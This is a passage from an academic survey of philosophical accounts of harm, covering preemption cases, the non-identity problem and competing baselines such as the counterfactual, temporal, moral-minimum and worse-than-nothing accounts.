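- A fielder catches a baseball that is heading in the direction of the moon, where it would have harmed two astronauts. It would have fallen to the ground anyway. Most people deny that the catch protected the astronauts.
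- A hotel guest hands back an unused drinks coupon, which the receptionist passes to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons. Most people deny that returning the coupon harmed the new guest.
- A loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before hired thugs arrive to do the same. Most people say that the loan shark harmed him.

In each case something else would have had the same effect, but people ignore this only in the third. Northcott concludes that framing strongly influences our judgements. In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, Northcott (2021) makes a parallel argument about causation, that intuition goes against the counterfactual theory in only some of these cases. This weakens the objection from preemption, but it doesn't tell us which judgements to give up. Few people's confidence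 that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper will depend on their opinion about the baseball.

### Judging without the comparison

These cases are much easier for non-comparative accounts, which don't depend on what would have happened otherwise. Harman's list of harms includes death and pain, so each gunman harms the man if each shot causes his death, and the coach harms Phil by hurting him. Batman's present doesn't put Robin in a bad state, so it isn't a harm. The temporal account also gives the right answers for Phil and Robin, since Phil is worse off than before and Robin is better off.

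Much here depends on what "causes" means. On a simple counterfactual theory of causation, neither shot causes the death, because the man would have died without it. Petersson describes David Lewis's remedy, which is to ask whether the death would have happened in exactly the same way. With only one bullet it would have been slightly different, so each shot affects how the man dies and can count as a cause. Petersson points out that this helps a non-comparative account but not the counterfactual comparative one, because a slightly different death would have been no better for the victim.

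A non-comparative account also has to treat death as a bad state. If it counts only states that are bad in themselves, a painless shooting is not a harm, whether there is one gunman or two, just as with the assassin's sleeping victim. Johansson and Risberg then alter the queue so that every pill leaves Batman slightly below zero, instead of far below it, where he would be without treatment. The first admirer causes him to be in a mildly bad state, but she has plainly not harmed him. Harman could call his state a remnant of the disease, as she does with the patient whose doctor scrapes away part of the film over his retina. But distinguishing a remnant from a new harm seems to require comparing his state with how he would have been without the pill.

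### What the event explains

Pitcovski proposes defining harm in terms of explanation, a relation meant to be broader than causation but narrower than counterfactual dependence. On this account, an event harms a person to the extent that the states that obtain because of it are bad for her and the states that fail to obtain because of it are good for her.

He gives an example of dependence without explanation. A new wall spoils the view from Noah's flat, and a tree blossoms in the wall's shade. The tree would not have blossomed without the wall, and in the nearest possible world where it doesn't blossom, there is no wall. The spoiling of the view therefore depends on the blossom, but only the wall explains it, so only the wall harms Noah. Explanation can also hold without causation. If a woman joins a cult against her mother's wishes, her joining explains why her mother's desire is frustrated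 but doesn't cause the frustration, because the frustration consists in her joining.

Suppose one sniper's bullet kills a man, and another's hits him when he is already dead. The first shot explains why he lost the rest of his life, even though he would have lost it anyway, and the second does not. Plural harm failed to draw this distinction. Pitcovski doesn't commit to a theory of explanation, and some theories may imply that the two shots explain the loss only jointly. In that case he would fall back on a plural version of his own account, which would have the same weaknesses as Feit's.

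Critics replied in 2024. They first corrected the formula, which counted the good states an event prevents but not the bad ones. Suppose a pill reduces a man's pain from 10 to 5. The remaining pain exists partly because of the pill, and the formula left out the worse pain the pill prevented, so it classified the pill as a harm. Under the corrected formula, an event is a harm when the states it prevents have a higher total value than the states it brings about.

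They then posed a dilemma about whether an event can explain why a state does not obtain even if that state would not have obtained without the event. To see why this matters, suppose Serena has three drugs. The first would give Rupert 200 units of pleasure. The second would give him a headache worth −100 but numb the rest of his body, so he couldn't feel anything worse. The third would give him pain worth −200. She gives him the second, and would otherwise have given him the third.

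If the answer is yes, Serena's act doesn't explain why Rupert missed the pleasure, since he would have missed it anyway, but it does explain why he avoided the pain worth −200. The prevented state is then worth −200 and the actual one −100. This implies that Serena did not harm him, which is the same mistake as the one about the coach.

Suppose instead that the answer is no. Then her act can also explain the missing pleasure, and the prevented states add up to 200 − 200 = 0. Since 0 is higher than −100, she harmed him. But now suppose there is no first drug, and Serena's alternative is to give Rupert nothing, which would have left him free of pain. She gives him the second drug. This is a plain case of harm, and the counterfactual comparative account gets it right. But on Pitcovski's account, her act explains the absence of two states, being free of pain (0) and being in the worse pain (−200).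 They add up to −200, which is lower than −100, so she did not harm him. Taking the average instead doesn't help, because the average of 0 and −200 is −100, the same as what he actually suffers.

The dilemma is a serious problem for the arithmetic. Rupert could not have been both free of pain and in agony, so adding the two together seems wrong, but the account needs some rule for choosing between them. The obvious rule is to choose what would actually have happened, but that raises the problem of the coach again.

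It may be less of a problem for the idea behind the account, which is that harm can depend on non-causal explanation. In a case from Johansson and Risberg, stimulating certain nerve fibres makes Batman feel pain without *causing* the pain, because he feels it in virtue of the stimulation, a relation philosophers call grounding. The stimulation seems to harm him, but it doesn't count as harm on an account that requires causation.

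In *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, Thieme (2026) argues that philosophers have missed what cases of preemption and overdetermination really show, which is that harm and benefit depend on what grounds what as well as on what would otherwise have happened. Thieme argues that no version of the counterfactual account can meet this challenge, and defends a new account that gives grounding its own role. If that is right, choosing a different nearest world would not solve the problem, and neither would comparing groups of events or types of act.

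## When the act decides who will exist

Phil, Batman and the gunmen's victim would all have existed whatever anyone did to them, so each had some other level of well-being to compare with his actual one. But some acts affect who comes into existence. If someone would never have existed without the act that gave her a bad start in life, the nearest possible world without that act doesn't contain her, and it is hard to see how the act could have left her worse off.

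Parfit (1984) named this difficulty in *The Non-Identity Problem* and traced it to the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived more than a month earlier or later than they did, their child would have been someone else, and you would never have existed.

Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start, which affects him all his life, although his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Waiting would not have been better for her son, because he would never have existed, and a life worth living is not worse for him than no life at all.

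In another of Parfit's cases, a community has to choose between depleting its resources and conserving them. Compared with Conservation, Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The two policies also lead people to marry different partners and to conceive at different times. He thinks it plausible that after one or two centuries, nobody living in the community would have been born if it had chosen the other policy. (He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.) The people who later live badly under Depletion therefore owe their existence to it.

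Distance in time does not create the problem by itself. Parfit says that if someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, the act harms the child, because the same child would otherwise have walked through the wood unhurt.

### Five claims that cannot all be true

Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, works with a simpler case. If Wilma conceives now, her daughter Pebbles will be incurably blind but will have a life worth living. If she first takes a pill once a day for two months, she will instead have a sighted son, Rocks. She conceives now, and her choice affects nobody else. A slightly condensed version of his argument gives five claims:

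1. Wilma's act leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If it leaves nobody worse off in this way, it harms nobody.
3. If it harms nobody, it wrongs nobody.
4. If it wrongs nobody, it is not wrong.
5. It is wrong.

The first four claims imply that the fifth is false, so at least one of the five must be false. The counterfactual comparative account entails claim 2, so its defenders must reject one of the others. The temporal account doesn't avoid the problem, because it also implies that Pebbles is not harmed. Non-comparative accounts imply that claim 2 is false, since Wilma causes Pebbles to be blind and blindness is on lists like Harman's. Defenders of Unruh's hybrid account can also reject claim 2 if blindness counts as ill-being.

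Some philosophers reject claim 1 by questioning the facts about identity. Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, defends a coarser view of identity, on which the same child could be born either impaired or healthy. Boonin has a good reply to such proposals. Most people who think Wilma acts wrongly would still think so if they were sure the sighted child would be a different child.

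Claim 3 is false if Wilma violates one of Pebbles's rights without harming her. Parfit doubts that rights can solve the whole problem. He cites a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when she had him, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. Even if he had a right to a better start, he could say that he waived it. Parfit grants that some victims of Depletion might not waive their rights, so the objection to Depletion may rest partly on rights.

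Parfit rejects claim 4. He proposes principle Q, which holds that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Without appealing to harm, Q implies that Wilma should have waited, because Rocks would have had a better life than Pebbles. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* points out that act-consequentialists also reject claim 4, because they think an act can be wrong just because it produces less good than an alternative. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), Parfit later turned to principles on which giving someone a good life benefits that person.

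### Benefits that cannot justify the harm

Many people feel that Q leaves something out, because it bases the objection on the outcome and not on anything Wilma did to her daughter. Harman wants to keep the idea that Wilma wrongs Pebbles by harming her. Rejecting claim 2 would solve only half the problem, because Wilma also gave Pebbles everything good in her life, and Harman would still have to explain why that doesn't justify the harm.

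Harman's explanation is a principle. If a person would not have existed without a harmful act, and not acting would have given similar benefits to someone else, then the act's benefits to that person cannot help to justify the harm. Wilma has a reason to wait, which is to avoid causing blindness. The value of being alive gives her no reason to conceive now, because Rocks would have received the same kind of benefit if she had waited.

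The principle would be false if it applied to everyone. Suppose only one of two people, Ben and Sally, can receive a large benefit, which would give Sally a migraine but would not harm Ben. It may still be right to choose Sally. Harman thinks the difference is that Sally would go without the benefit if we chose Ben, whereas Pebbles would not exist to go without anything if Wilma waited. She presents this as a reply to an objection, not as a separate argument for the principle.

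Harman extends the principle to a lax policy on nuclear waste, which is convenient now but will cause many people to die young of cancer several hundred years later. The policy will almost certainly affect how many people are born, but nobody knows whether it will raise or lower the number. If it led to fewer people, refusing it would provide at least as many good lives, and the principle would condemn the policy. Harman puts the probability of this at roughly one half and concludes that we should not take the risk, just as nobody should fire into a forest with a 50% chance of hitting someone.

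The principle does not apply when the alternative is to create nobody. Harman mentions a woman who can only have deaf children, and an enslaved couple in 1800 whose child would be a slave. In these cases the benefits of life can count, and whether they are enough to justify the harm depends on how bad it is. She thinks nothing could justify conceiving a child who would suffer a year of total agony, even if the rest of the child's life were good. On her view, people disagree about the deaf child and the enslaved child because they disagree about how severe a harm the benefits of life can justify.

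One objection is that Harman's account makes almost every birth a harm, because nobody avoids everything on her list. She accepts this and says that the benefits of an ordinary life justify its harms. She even accepts that if you keep a couple late at dinner, and so change when they conceive, you harm their child. She thinks this has no practical consequences, because you can't tell whether keeping them or letting them go is more likely to do harm.

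This position is consistent, but harm explains less of the objection to conceiving Pebbles than it first seems to. If Wilma waits, she harms Rocks, who will also feel pain and die. Harman says that when both options would harm someone in the same way, that fact helps to justify the harm. The objection then comes down to Pebbles's blindness, which Rocks would not have had. This compares two different children, so it is closer to Q than to an ordinary complaint about injury.

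### A comparison for someone who would not have existed

Gardner (2015), in *A Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, also rejects claim 2, but she keeps a comparison in the definition of harm. Her existence account says that an event harms a person if and only if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for her. A state of affairs *T* is a harm for a person *S* if and only if:

1. an essential component of *T* is a condition in which *S* can be intrinsically better or worse off, and
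2. if *S* existed and *T* had not obtained, *S* would be better off with respect to that condition.

Gardner describes a case in which Barbara, who is using in vitro fertilisation, deliberately implants an embryo with a gene for poor health and discards the others. The embryo becomes a boy called Billy. If Barbara had not chosen that gene, Billy would not have existed, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that he was not harmed. Because the existence account includes the words "if *S* existed", it compares Billy's actual condition with how he would be if he existed without poor health. Gardner suggests that he would then have received gene therapy after birth and been better off. On this account, his poor health is therefore a harm, and Barbara caused it.

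Both counterfactuals about Billy can be true, because they concern different worlds. Gardner argues that we already use the second when we judge diseases. We think cystic fibrosis is bad for someone because without it she could sleep and breathe easily. We don't think to object that she would not exist if her parents had never conceived her.

Boonin replies with the example of Mort, who is mortal. We may assume that Mort would be better off if he existed and were immortal, so the account implies that his mortality is a harm and that his parents harmed him by conceiving him. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, and to lacking X-ray vision or an immunity to cancer. Although the account was designed to include a comparison, it makes every conception a harm, which non-comparative accounts also come close to doing.

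Gardner had anticipated a similar objection about telekinesis. She grants that lacking such powers may be a harm, but adds that the reason against causing a harm is weaker the more the world would have to change for the harm to be absent. A world of immortal humans would be very different from ours, so the fact that a child will be mortal gives parents almost no reason not to conceive. Gardner welcomes the principle's further implication that Barbara's act is less objectionable than that of a woman who damages her child's health by taking a drug during pregnancy.

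But the principle also makes the objection to Wilma depend on how close doctors are to curing Pebbles's kind of blindness. If a cure were close, the world where Pebbles can see would be nearer, and the reason against conceiving her would be stronger. If a cure were centuries away, that reason would be weaker. Yet in either case Wilma could have had a sighted child by taking the pills, and that seems to be what matters.

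Boonin also doubts that harm of this sort wrongs anyone. Pebbles could complain only that she would be better off in a world that Wilma could not have brought about. He adds the case of Betty, who can have only blind children and has one. She harms her son exactly as Wilma harms Pebbles, so if this kind of harm makes Wilma's act wrong, it makes Betty's wrong too, which he finds much harder to believe. Harman can treat the two women differently because Betty's alternative would have benefited nobody, but the existence account by itself gives no reason to do so.

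### A person made of two children

Another way to reject claim 1 is to find a different victim. In a 2019 paper on harm in non-identity cases, Johansson considers a version of Wilma's case in which her sick son is called Will and the healthy child she could have had is Liam. If merely possible people exist in some thin sense, as Timothy Williamson's metaphysics allows, there may also be an object made up of Will and Liam, which Johansson calls William.

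William shares Will's brain, so he has Will's thoughts and pains. If Wilma had waited, William would have had Liam's thoughts and pains instead. Suppose Will's life is worth 5 and Liam's would have been worth 80. Wilma's act then leaves William worse off by 75, so even the counterfactual comparative account implies that she harmed someone.

The view has implications that are hard to accept. Wilma would also have harmed a compound of all her possible children, and a vast number of other compounds. And for any badly-off person there is presumably a compound of that person and some possible happy one, which we would harm by not creating the happy person. Johansson doesn't accept the metaphysics and claims only that the view deserves attention. Even if William exists, it is doubtful that anyone who objects to Wilma's choice does so on his behalf.

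### What the community could have done

Roberts (2007) argues in *The Non-identity Fallacy* that Depletion should not be grouped with cases where the agent could not have done better for the person. Wilma, for example, had no way to give Pebbles sight. In Depletion, however, the community could have conserved its resources, and the same people might still have been born afterwards, though this was extremely unlikely.

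Take Jaime, who lives badly because of Depletion. Suppose that just before the community chose, his chance of existing was one in a billion under either policy, and that his life would be worth 40 under Depletion and 80 under Conservation. If not existing counts as 0, his expected well-being (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) was 40 billionths under Depletion and 80 billionths under Conservation.

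The usual argument is that Conservation would almost certainly have prevented Jaime from existing. Roberts replies that, judged beforehand, Depletion would almost certainly have prevented it too. We go wrong if we compare his tiny chance of existing under Conservation with his actual existence under Depletion, or if we compare his chances under both policies but assume that Depletion gave him the better one.

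Roberts illustrates this with a thief who steals from a lottery jackpot before the draw. The theft takes 20.73 seconds, and this timing helps to bring up the number held by William (a different William from Johansson's). He would almost certainly have lost without the theft. But as far as the thief could foresee, he would have had the same chance of a bigger prize if she had just stood there taking deep breaths. Roberts concludes that the thief harmed him, and that the community harmed Jaime in the same way.

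Roberts rejects claim 2 for Depletion by replacing what would have happened with what the agents could have done. She does not decide whether Jaime's harm is the tiny difference in expected well-being or the whole difference of 40 between his two possible lives. The lottery example may be persuasive for another reason. William's ticket entitled him to the full jackpot, so he could object to the theft even if it left him better off. It is less clear that Jaime had any comparable entitlement.

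Roberts (2019), in *Why Wear Blinders?*, agrees with Boonin that Wilma does nothing wrong, but uses a new case to develop the point about options. Warren has put his sperm and a donor egg in a dish. Just before fertilisation he adds a chemical that will impair the resulting child, Percy, perhaps because someone has paid him $100. If he hadn't added it, he would have thrown the contents away. Percy's life is worth living and he would not otherwise have existed, so on the counterfactual comparative account Warren did not harm him. Yet Warren could have let fertilisation proceed without the chemical, and Percy would then have been healthy.

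Boonin agrees that Warren acts wrongly and divides Warren's conduct into two choices. Warren first decides to tamper with the dish, which makes Percy worse off than he would otherwise have been. He then decides to add the chemical instead of discarding the contents, and this second choice does not make Percy worse off. The division gives the right verdict, but it is less convincing if Warren chose among all three options at once.

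### Accepting that nobody is harmed

Boonin's solution is to reject claim 5. He holds that Wilma harms nobody and does nothing wrong. He admits that this sounds implausible, but argues that there is a problem only because it does. Avoiding the conclusion does not solve the problem, he says, if it requires us to accept something even harder to believe, such as that all parents wrong their children.

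This is easier to accept for Wilma than for Depletion or nuclear waste. Boonin thinks the reasoning is the same in all of them, so a generation could knowingly leave its distant successors with much worse lives and do nothing wrong, provided those lives were worth living and nobody else suffered. Roberts calls the position "sweepingly exculpatory". *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* argues that it also permits creating someone whose life is not worth living instead of someone else with a very good life. If so, the position is harder to accept than it seems from Wilma's case, since the person created in this choice has every reason to complain.

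### Policies that change who is born

The counterfactual comparative account gives ordinary verdicts about how an energy or transport policy affects people alive now and people who would be born either way. The second group shrinks with each generation. A policy that led to a nuclear waste leak in thirty years would harm many people who would have existed without it. If the leak came in three hundred years, the policy might harm nobody, however many people the leak killed, as long as their lives had been worth living. A rule that only forbids harming particular people would then do little to rule out a policy because of its most distant effects, even if those were its largest.

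The rule can also distort choices whose effects come much sooner. Parfit imagines a state that can fund only one of two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women and treat a condition that disables the child. The other would test women before they conceive and advise those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months. Either programme would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would leave 1,000 children a year worse off than they would have been, but cancelling the other tests would leave no child worse off, because the disabled children would not have existed if their mothers had waited.

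Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile and would prefer testing before conception if it prevented a few more disabilities. Harman thinks testing during pregnancy prevents a somewhat worse harm, for the same reason she thinks it worse to deafen a child than to conceive a deaf one. Someone who considered only harms as defined by the counterfactual comparative account would have to choose testing during pregnancy even if testing before conception would prevent ten times as many disabilities.

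Officials could instead have duties to whoever ends up in a certain position. In an example from Caspar Hare that Boonin discusses, a safety official called Tess introduces new road rules, which change who has accidents. Jill suffers a minor injury, but without the rules Jack would have suffered a serious one. Tess has left Jill worse off, but she has done her job, which is to make injuries less severe for accident victims, whoever they are. Hare thinks Wilma has a similar duty to "her child", whoever that turns out to be. Boonin replies that Tess has her duty because she agreed to it when she took the job, and that Wilma made no such agreement. He may be right about Wilma, but a government could still give its regulators such a duty towards future generations.

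Even accounts that classify distant cancers as harms can exclude other losses. In a milder version of Parfit's case, which he calls Lesser Depletion, people two centuries from now live much better than we do, but far less well than others would have lived under Conservation. Nobody need be in pain or ill because of the policy, so a non-comparative account may imply that it harms no one. Q still implies that the outcome is worse, but only if the two policies would lead to the same number of people. For policies that also change the number, Parfit thought we needed a wider principle, which he called Theory X.

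## Which baseline: before, otherwise, nothing or what is owed

It is hard to say whether a policy like Parfit's Lesser Depletion harms anyone or only fails to produce something better. The same question arises when everyone involved already exists, and philosophers usually discuss it using an example about golf clubs.

### The golf clubs

In an example from Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman's change of mind harmed Robin. Bradley thinks that Batman merely failed to benefit him. The difficulty of separating harming from failing to benefit is called the omission problem.

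The account doesn't imply that missing a benefit is always a harm. It requires an event without which the person would have been better off, and often there is none. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) accept this point in *Doing Harm* and illustrate it with an example of Justin Klocksiem's. Clark wonders for no particular reason whether to give Jimmy a $50 bill, and decides not to. If he hadn't decided that, he might have stayed undecided or forgotten about it, and Jimmy still wouldn't have the money. Batman's case is different because he had already planned the gift and would otherwise have given it.

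Hanna defends the account's verdict that Batman harmed Robin. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin by changing Batman's mind, which prevented Robin from getting the clubs. Batman's change of mind had the same effect on Robin, so it harmed him too. To show that preventing a benefit can be a harm, Hanna imagines someone who steals medicine on its way to a patient who will die without it. He thinks the harm to Robin is real but tiny. Anyone who disagrees could count only losses above a certain size, but the account would still imply that Batman harms Robin if he decides to keep a large sum of money instead. Hanna accepts that this harm would be large, but denies that its size gives Batman a strong moral reason to hand over the money.

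The stolen medicine case may support Hanna's view less than it seems to, because the patient dies while Robin ends up fine. Unruh's pair of cases shows why this difference matters. In one, Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain; in the other, she stops a driver who is about to deliver his Christmas present. On Unruh's hybrid account, Bob suffers harm in the ambulance case because he is still in pain, but he only misses a benefit when the present doesn't arrive. Hanna has to treat the two cases as differing in how much Bob loses.

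Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, accepts that Robin suffers harm but denies that Batman does harm to him. His solution separates the existence of harm from responsibility for it. Stubbing your toe is an instrumental harm, because it harms you by producing pain. The pain is a final harm, because it doesn't harm you by producing something else. According to Klocksiem, an agent does harm to someone if and only if the agent is responsible for a final harm to that person. The responsibility can be of either kind:

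- *causal*, if the agent starts a chain of causes that leads to the final harm or contributes substantially to it
- *moral*, if the agent causes the final harm by violating an obligation, or fails in an obligation to prevent or reduce it

Klocksiem thinks Batman is not responsible in either way, since he played only a passive part and presumably didn't owe Robin any clubs.

Carlson and colleagues reply that critics of the account mostly object to the claim that Batman's *decision* harmed Robin, which Klocksiem still accepts. Klocksiem could say that these critics confuse a harmful decision with a person doing harm. But it is hard to see how Batman could do something that harms Robin without harming Robin. If Batman performs a kick, he kicks, and "harm" seems to work the same way.

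They also ask what the final harm to Robin could be. He isn't in pain. He still uses his old clubs, but if he hadn't, he would have borrowed another set or not played, and been no better off. The only candidate left seems to be a negative event, such as Robin's *not* being as happy as the new clubs would have made him. But if negative events exist, there is one for every benefit anyone misses. Jimmy then suffers harm by not getting $50, and if he does get it, he suffers harm by not getting $1,000. Klocksiem's defence therefore brings back the implication the account had avoided.

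The defence also gives an odd result when Batman gives Robin the worse of two sets of clubs. Batman contributes a great deal to Robin's owning the worse set, so the defence implies that he harms Robin. It also implies that he would have done no harm if he had kept both sets. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because the defence counts the generous act as harmful.

Feit (2019), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, accepts that cases like Batman's are cases of harming, and calls them preventive harms. He argues that we can explain away the intuition that they harm nobody, and says that his view fits various plausible views about harm's moral significance. Folland objects that the cases Feit uses against common-sense views about harm's importance are not counterexamples. She also discusses Kaila Draper's challenge to the view that death harms people by depriving them of goods. Failing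 to win the lottery deprives people of goods too, but only death seems to be a misfortune that merits negative emotions. Folland thinks the counterfactual comparative account faces a parallel challenge.

Whether Robin has lost anything depends on what we compare his situation with. His clubs are the same as the day before, but worse than the ones he would have had if Batman had kept to his plan.

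### The person's earlier state

On the temporal account, Batman doesn't harm Robin because Robin is no worse off than he was before. The account requires no claims about what would have happened otherwise, so it avoids the difficulties about nearest possible worlds.

The best-known problem for the before-and-after baseline is the patient whose doctor slows his decline without stopping it. Immerman explains that the disease and the treatment both affect the patient between the two times, so comparing before and after can't separate their effects. Medical researchers deal with this by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. Immerman concludes that a good baseline should hold external factors constant. The original disease is external to the treatment because the treatment didn't cause it and the patient would have had it anyway. A second illness caused by the treatment is not external,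 so the baseline should leave it out.

Unruh avoids the problem by separating harm from harming. Zhou uses the earlier state to define harming as well, but adds causation. On this variant of the causal account, an event harms a person if and only if it *causes* her to be worse off than she was before. The disease causes the decline and the treatment does not, so only the disease harms the patient. Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about causation rather than a theory of it, and so has to assume that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false.

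Immerman argues against a similar view with his case in which someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The push leaves her worse off than she was a moment earlier, but it benefits her overall. Zhou can answer that the account concerns harm in one respect, and that the push did harm her knee. But an overall assessment should also count the fact that the push prevented the collision. The collision wasn't part of her earlier state, so we can include it only by considering what would have happened without the push.

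Injuries that stop someone from getting better are also a problem for the causal version. In a case from Johansson and Risberg, Bamm-Bamm is recovering from a long illness. His mother, Betty, has Munchausen syndrome by proxy, a disorder that leads carers to make or keep someone ill, and she gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. Suppose his well-being was at 40 and would have risen to 90, but the drug keeps it at 40. The drug hasn't made him worse off than he was before, so the account implies that Betty didn't harm him.

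Unruh discusses a similar case in which a doctor's drug delays a patient's recovery. She replies that the patient is still worse off than before he fell ill, and that the drug makes this harm more severe by making it last longer. That seems right, but it moves the baseline from just before the drug to before the illness. A defender of Zhou's account could do the same for Bamm-Bamm, but would then have to say which earlier time counts and why. Unruh allows that if the doctor harms the patient and the temporal account can't explain why, the account works less well for harming than for harm.

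### What the agent would otherwise have done, or owed

The counterfactual comparative account holds the disease constant and gives the right results for the declining patient, the pedestrian and Bamm-Bamm. It goes wrong with Phil, whom the coach would otherwise have dismembered, because it compares the choking with another harmful act. An act can be much better than dismembering someone and still be very bad for him. A kind alternative distorts the comparison in the other direction. Immerman points out in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that the account counts his kind words to a sad friend as a harm if he would otherwise have cheered her up even more with a meal.

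Immerman's second lesson is therefore that a good baseline should replace the event with a neutral one. If "neutral" means neither helping nor harming, this requirement is circular. Immerman thinks the circularity is acceptable in a test that accounts of harm have to pass. But an account that uses a neutral baseline should, if possible, explain neutrality in other terms, for example by appealing to morality.

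An agent does the moral minimum if he fulfils his obligations and does no more. The coach would have done the moral minimum if he had ignored Phil or nodded at him calmly, but not if he had given him a kidney. On the moral-minimum account, an act harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been had the agent done the moral minimum. The choking therefore harms Phil. If a man neglects his dog but would otherwise have abused it, the counterfactual comparative account implies that the neglect benefits the dog. The moral-minimum account gives the plausible verdict that the neglect harms the dog, because the man had a duty to look after it.

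Immerman mentions two limitations that he doesn't consider fatal. The account covers only actions, because something like a falling branch has no obligations. And anyone who explains our obligations partly by a duty not to harm, as the philosopher W. D. Ross did, can't also define harm in terms of obligations.

He thinks a third problem is more serious. A dog runs out of a house and is about to attack his toddler, and he can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures its shoulder. He was obliged to throw the rock, so he did the moral minimum, and the account implies he didn't harm the dog. But he plainly did harm it, and was right to. The account can also imply harm where there is none. If he promises to do something nice for his in-laws and does slightly less, he leaves them worse off than he should have, but he has still helped them.

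This leads Immerman to his third lesson, that a baseline should not equate harming someone with failing in an obligation to them. He then says that neglecting a dog may be very wrong without being a harm. He thinks this also preserves the idea that harming is worse than failing to help, other things being equal. A man who lets his niece drown when he is meant to be watching her at the beach does something terrible, but drowning her himself would be worse.

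### The expected course of events

The philosopher Robert Nozick used a different moral baseline in his 1969 paper "Coercion". To distinguish threats from offers, he proposed comparing what someone says he will do with the "normal or expected course of events". Roughly, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been in that course of events, and an offer if it makes the consequences of accepting better. Nozick meant "expected" to cover both what people would predict and what morality requires.

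What normally happens and what morality requires can differ. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who beats a man every morning tells him that he won't beat him the next day if the man does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner shouldn't beat him at all. In another example, a dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict says that he will now supply them only if the addict beats someone up. This is a threat compared with what normally happens, because the addict normally gets the drugs for money, though morality may not require the dealer to supply them. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which makes both proposals threats.

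Nozick's baselines are easy to adapt to harm, though he was not defining it. If the slave owner gives a lighter beating than usual, he leaves the enslaved man better off than normal but worse off than morality requires. The man would prefer no beating, so on Nozick's rule the owner harms him. The rule also implies that Batman harms Robin if he stops giving him a yearly present, but that someone who has never given Robin anything does not harm him by continuing to give nothing. This may be plausible when the recipient has come to rely on the gift, but otherwise it penalises the giver for having been generous.

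The predictive half of the standard avoids circularity, but "normal" can mean either what this agent usually does or what people in his position usually do. The moral half still faces the problem of the attacking dog, because morality requires the parent to throw the rock. If parents also normally throw it, the rule implies that the rock doesn't harm the dog.

### Doing nothing to the person

Immerman wants a baseline without moral content. On his *worse than nothing account*, an act harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than if the agent had done nothing to her. The coach harms Phil, who would have been fine if the coach had left him alone, and the parent harms the dog. The doctor doesn't harm the declining patient. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the clubs, because in keeping them he does nothing to Robin. The account can also cover a falling branch, because we can ask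 how a person would have fared if the branch had done nothing to her.

The account matches some of the ways we talk about harm. If someone complains that a police officer harmed him, the officer's reply "I didn't do anything to him" sounds like a denial, while "I was just doing what I was supposed to" sounds like an excuse for a harm the officer did cause.

Immerman leaves open exactly what "doing nothing" means. Almost everything we do affects others slightly, since even breathing uses up oxygen in a shared room. The phrase could mean doing virtually nothing, or it could mean neither harming nor benefiting anyone, in which case the account is circular again. He is more definite about timing, and compares the act with doing nothing *during the same period*. If someone poisons your drink, then changes their mind and knocks the glass from your hand, the second act benefits you even if you get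 a small cut. Without the restriction on timing, we would compare it with a world where the drink was never poisoned and you had no cut.

It is also unclear what counts as doing something *to* a person. The Joker speaks only to Batman. If that isn't doing something to Robin, the Joker could persuade Batman to keep the clubs without doing anything to Robin, so he doesn't harm Robin. But by the same reasoning, a man who hires a killer might do nothing to the victim. Immerman probably has to include what people do to others through a third person, in which case the Joker harms Robin although Batman doesn't.

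Another problem is that many failures at work would no longer count as harms. If the pharmacist had done nothing, the sick child would have had no medicine, so the partial dose benefited her. Immerman could say that the pharmacist wronged the child without harming her, as he does about neglect. That is harder to accept here, because the case seemed a clear example of harm. His account can also give strange results about events inside the body. He accepts that if a man's heart explodes, this is a failure to help him and not a harm, provided this is no worse for him than if his heart had simply stopped.

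Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, think the account has a fatal flaw, which appears when someone does two things at once. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. If he hadn't sung, he would still have kicked him. Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard while singing her a nicer song. If she hadn't kicked her, she would still have sung. Suppose doing nothing leaves each victim's well-being at 0. The hard kick takes away 30 and the nice song adds 10, while the softer kick takes away 10 and the nicer song adds 30.

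| Act | Actual level | If the agent had done nothing to the victim | Without that act | Worse than nothing account | Counterfactual comparative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's song | −20 | 0 | −30 | Harm of 20 | Benefit of 10 |
| Alexandra's kick | 20 | 0 | 30 | Benefit of 20 | Harm of 10 |

On Immerman's account, the song harms Brian and, assuming that benefit is the reverse of harm, the kick benefits Brianna. The account goes wrong because its baseline, doing nothing to the victim, removes both acts, when the question is about only one of them.

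Immerman could say that each person performs a single act of kicking while singing. But then he couldn't say that Alexandra does one thing that harms Brianna and another that doesn't. He could instead ask whether Alexandra's total effect on Brianna is harmful. The answer is no, which seems right, but Johansson and Risberg object that this no longer settles when an act harms someone, which is what the account was supposed to do. The answer is still useful, because someone looking back on a course of treatment may care more about its total effect than about each injection.

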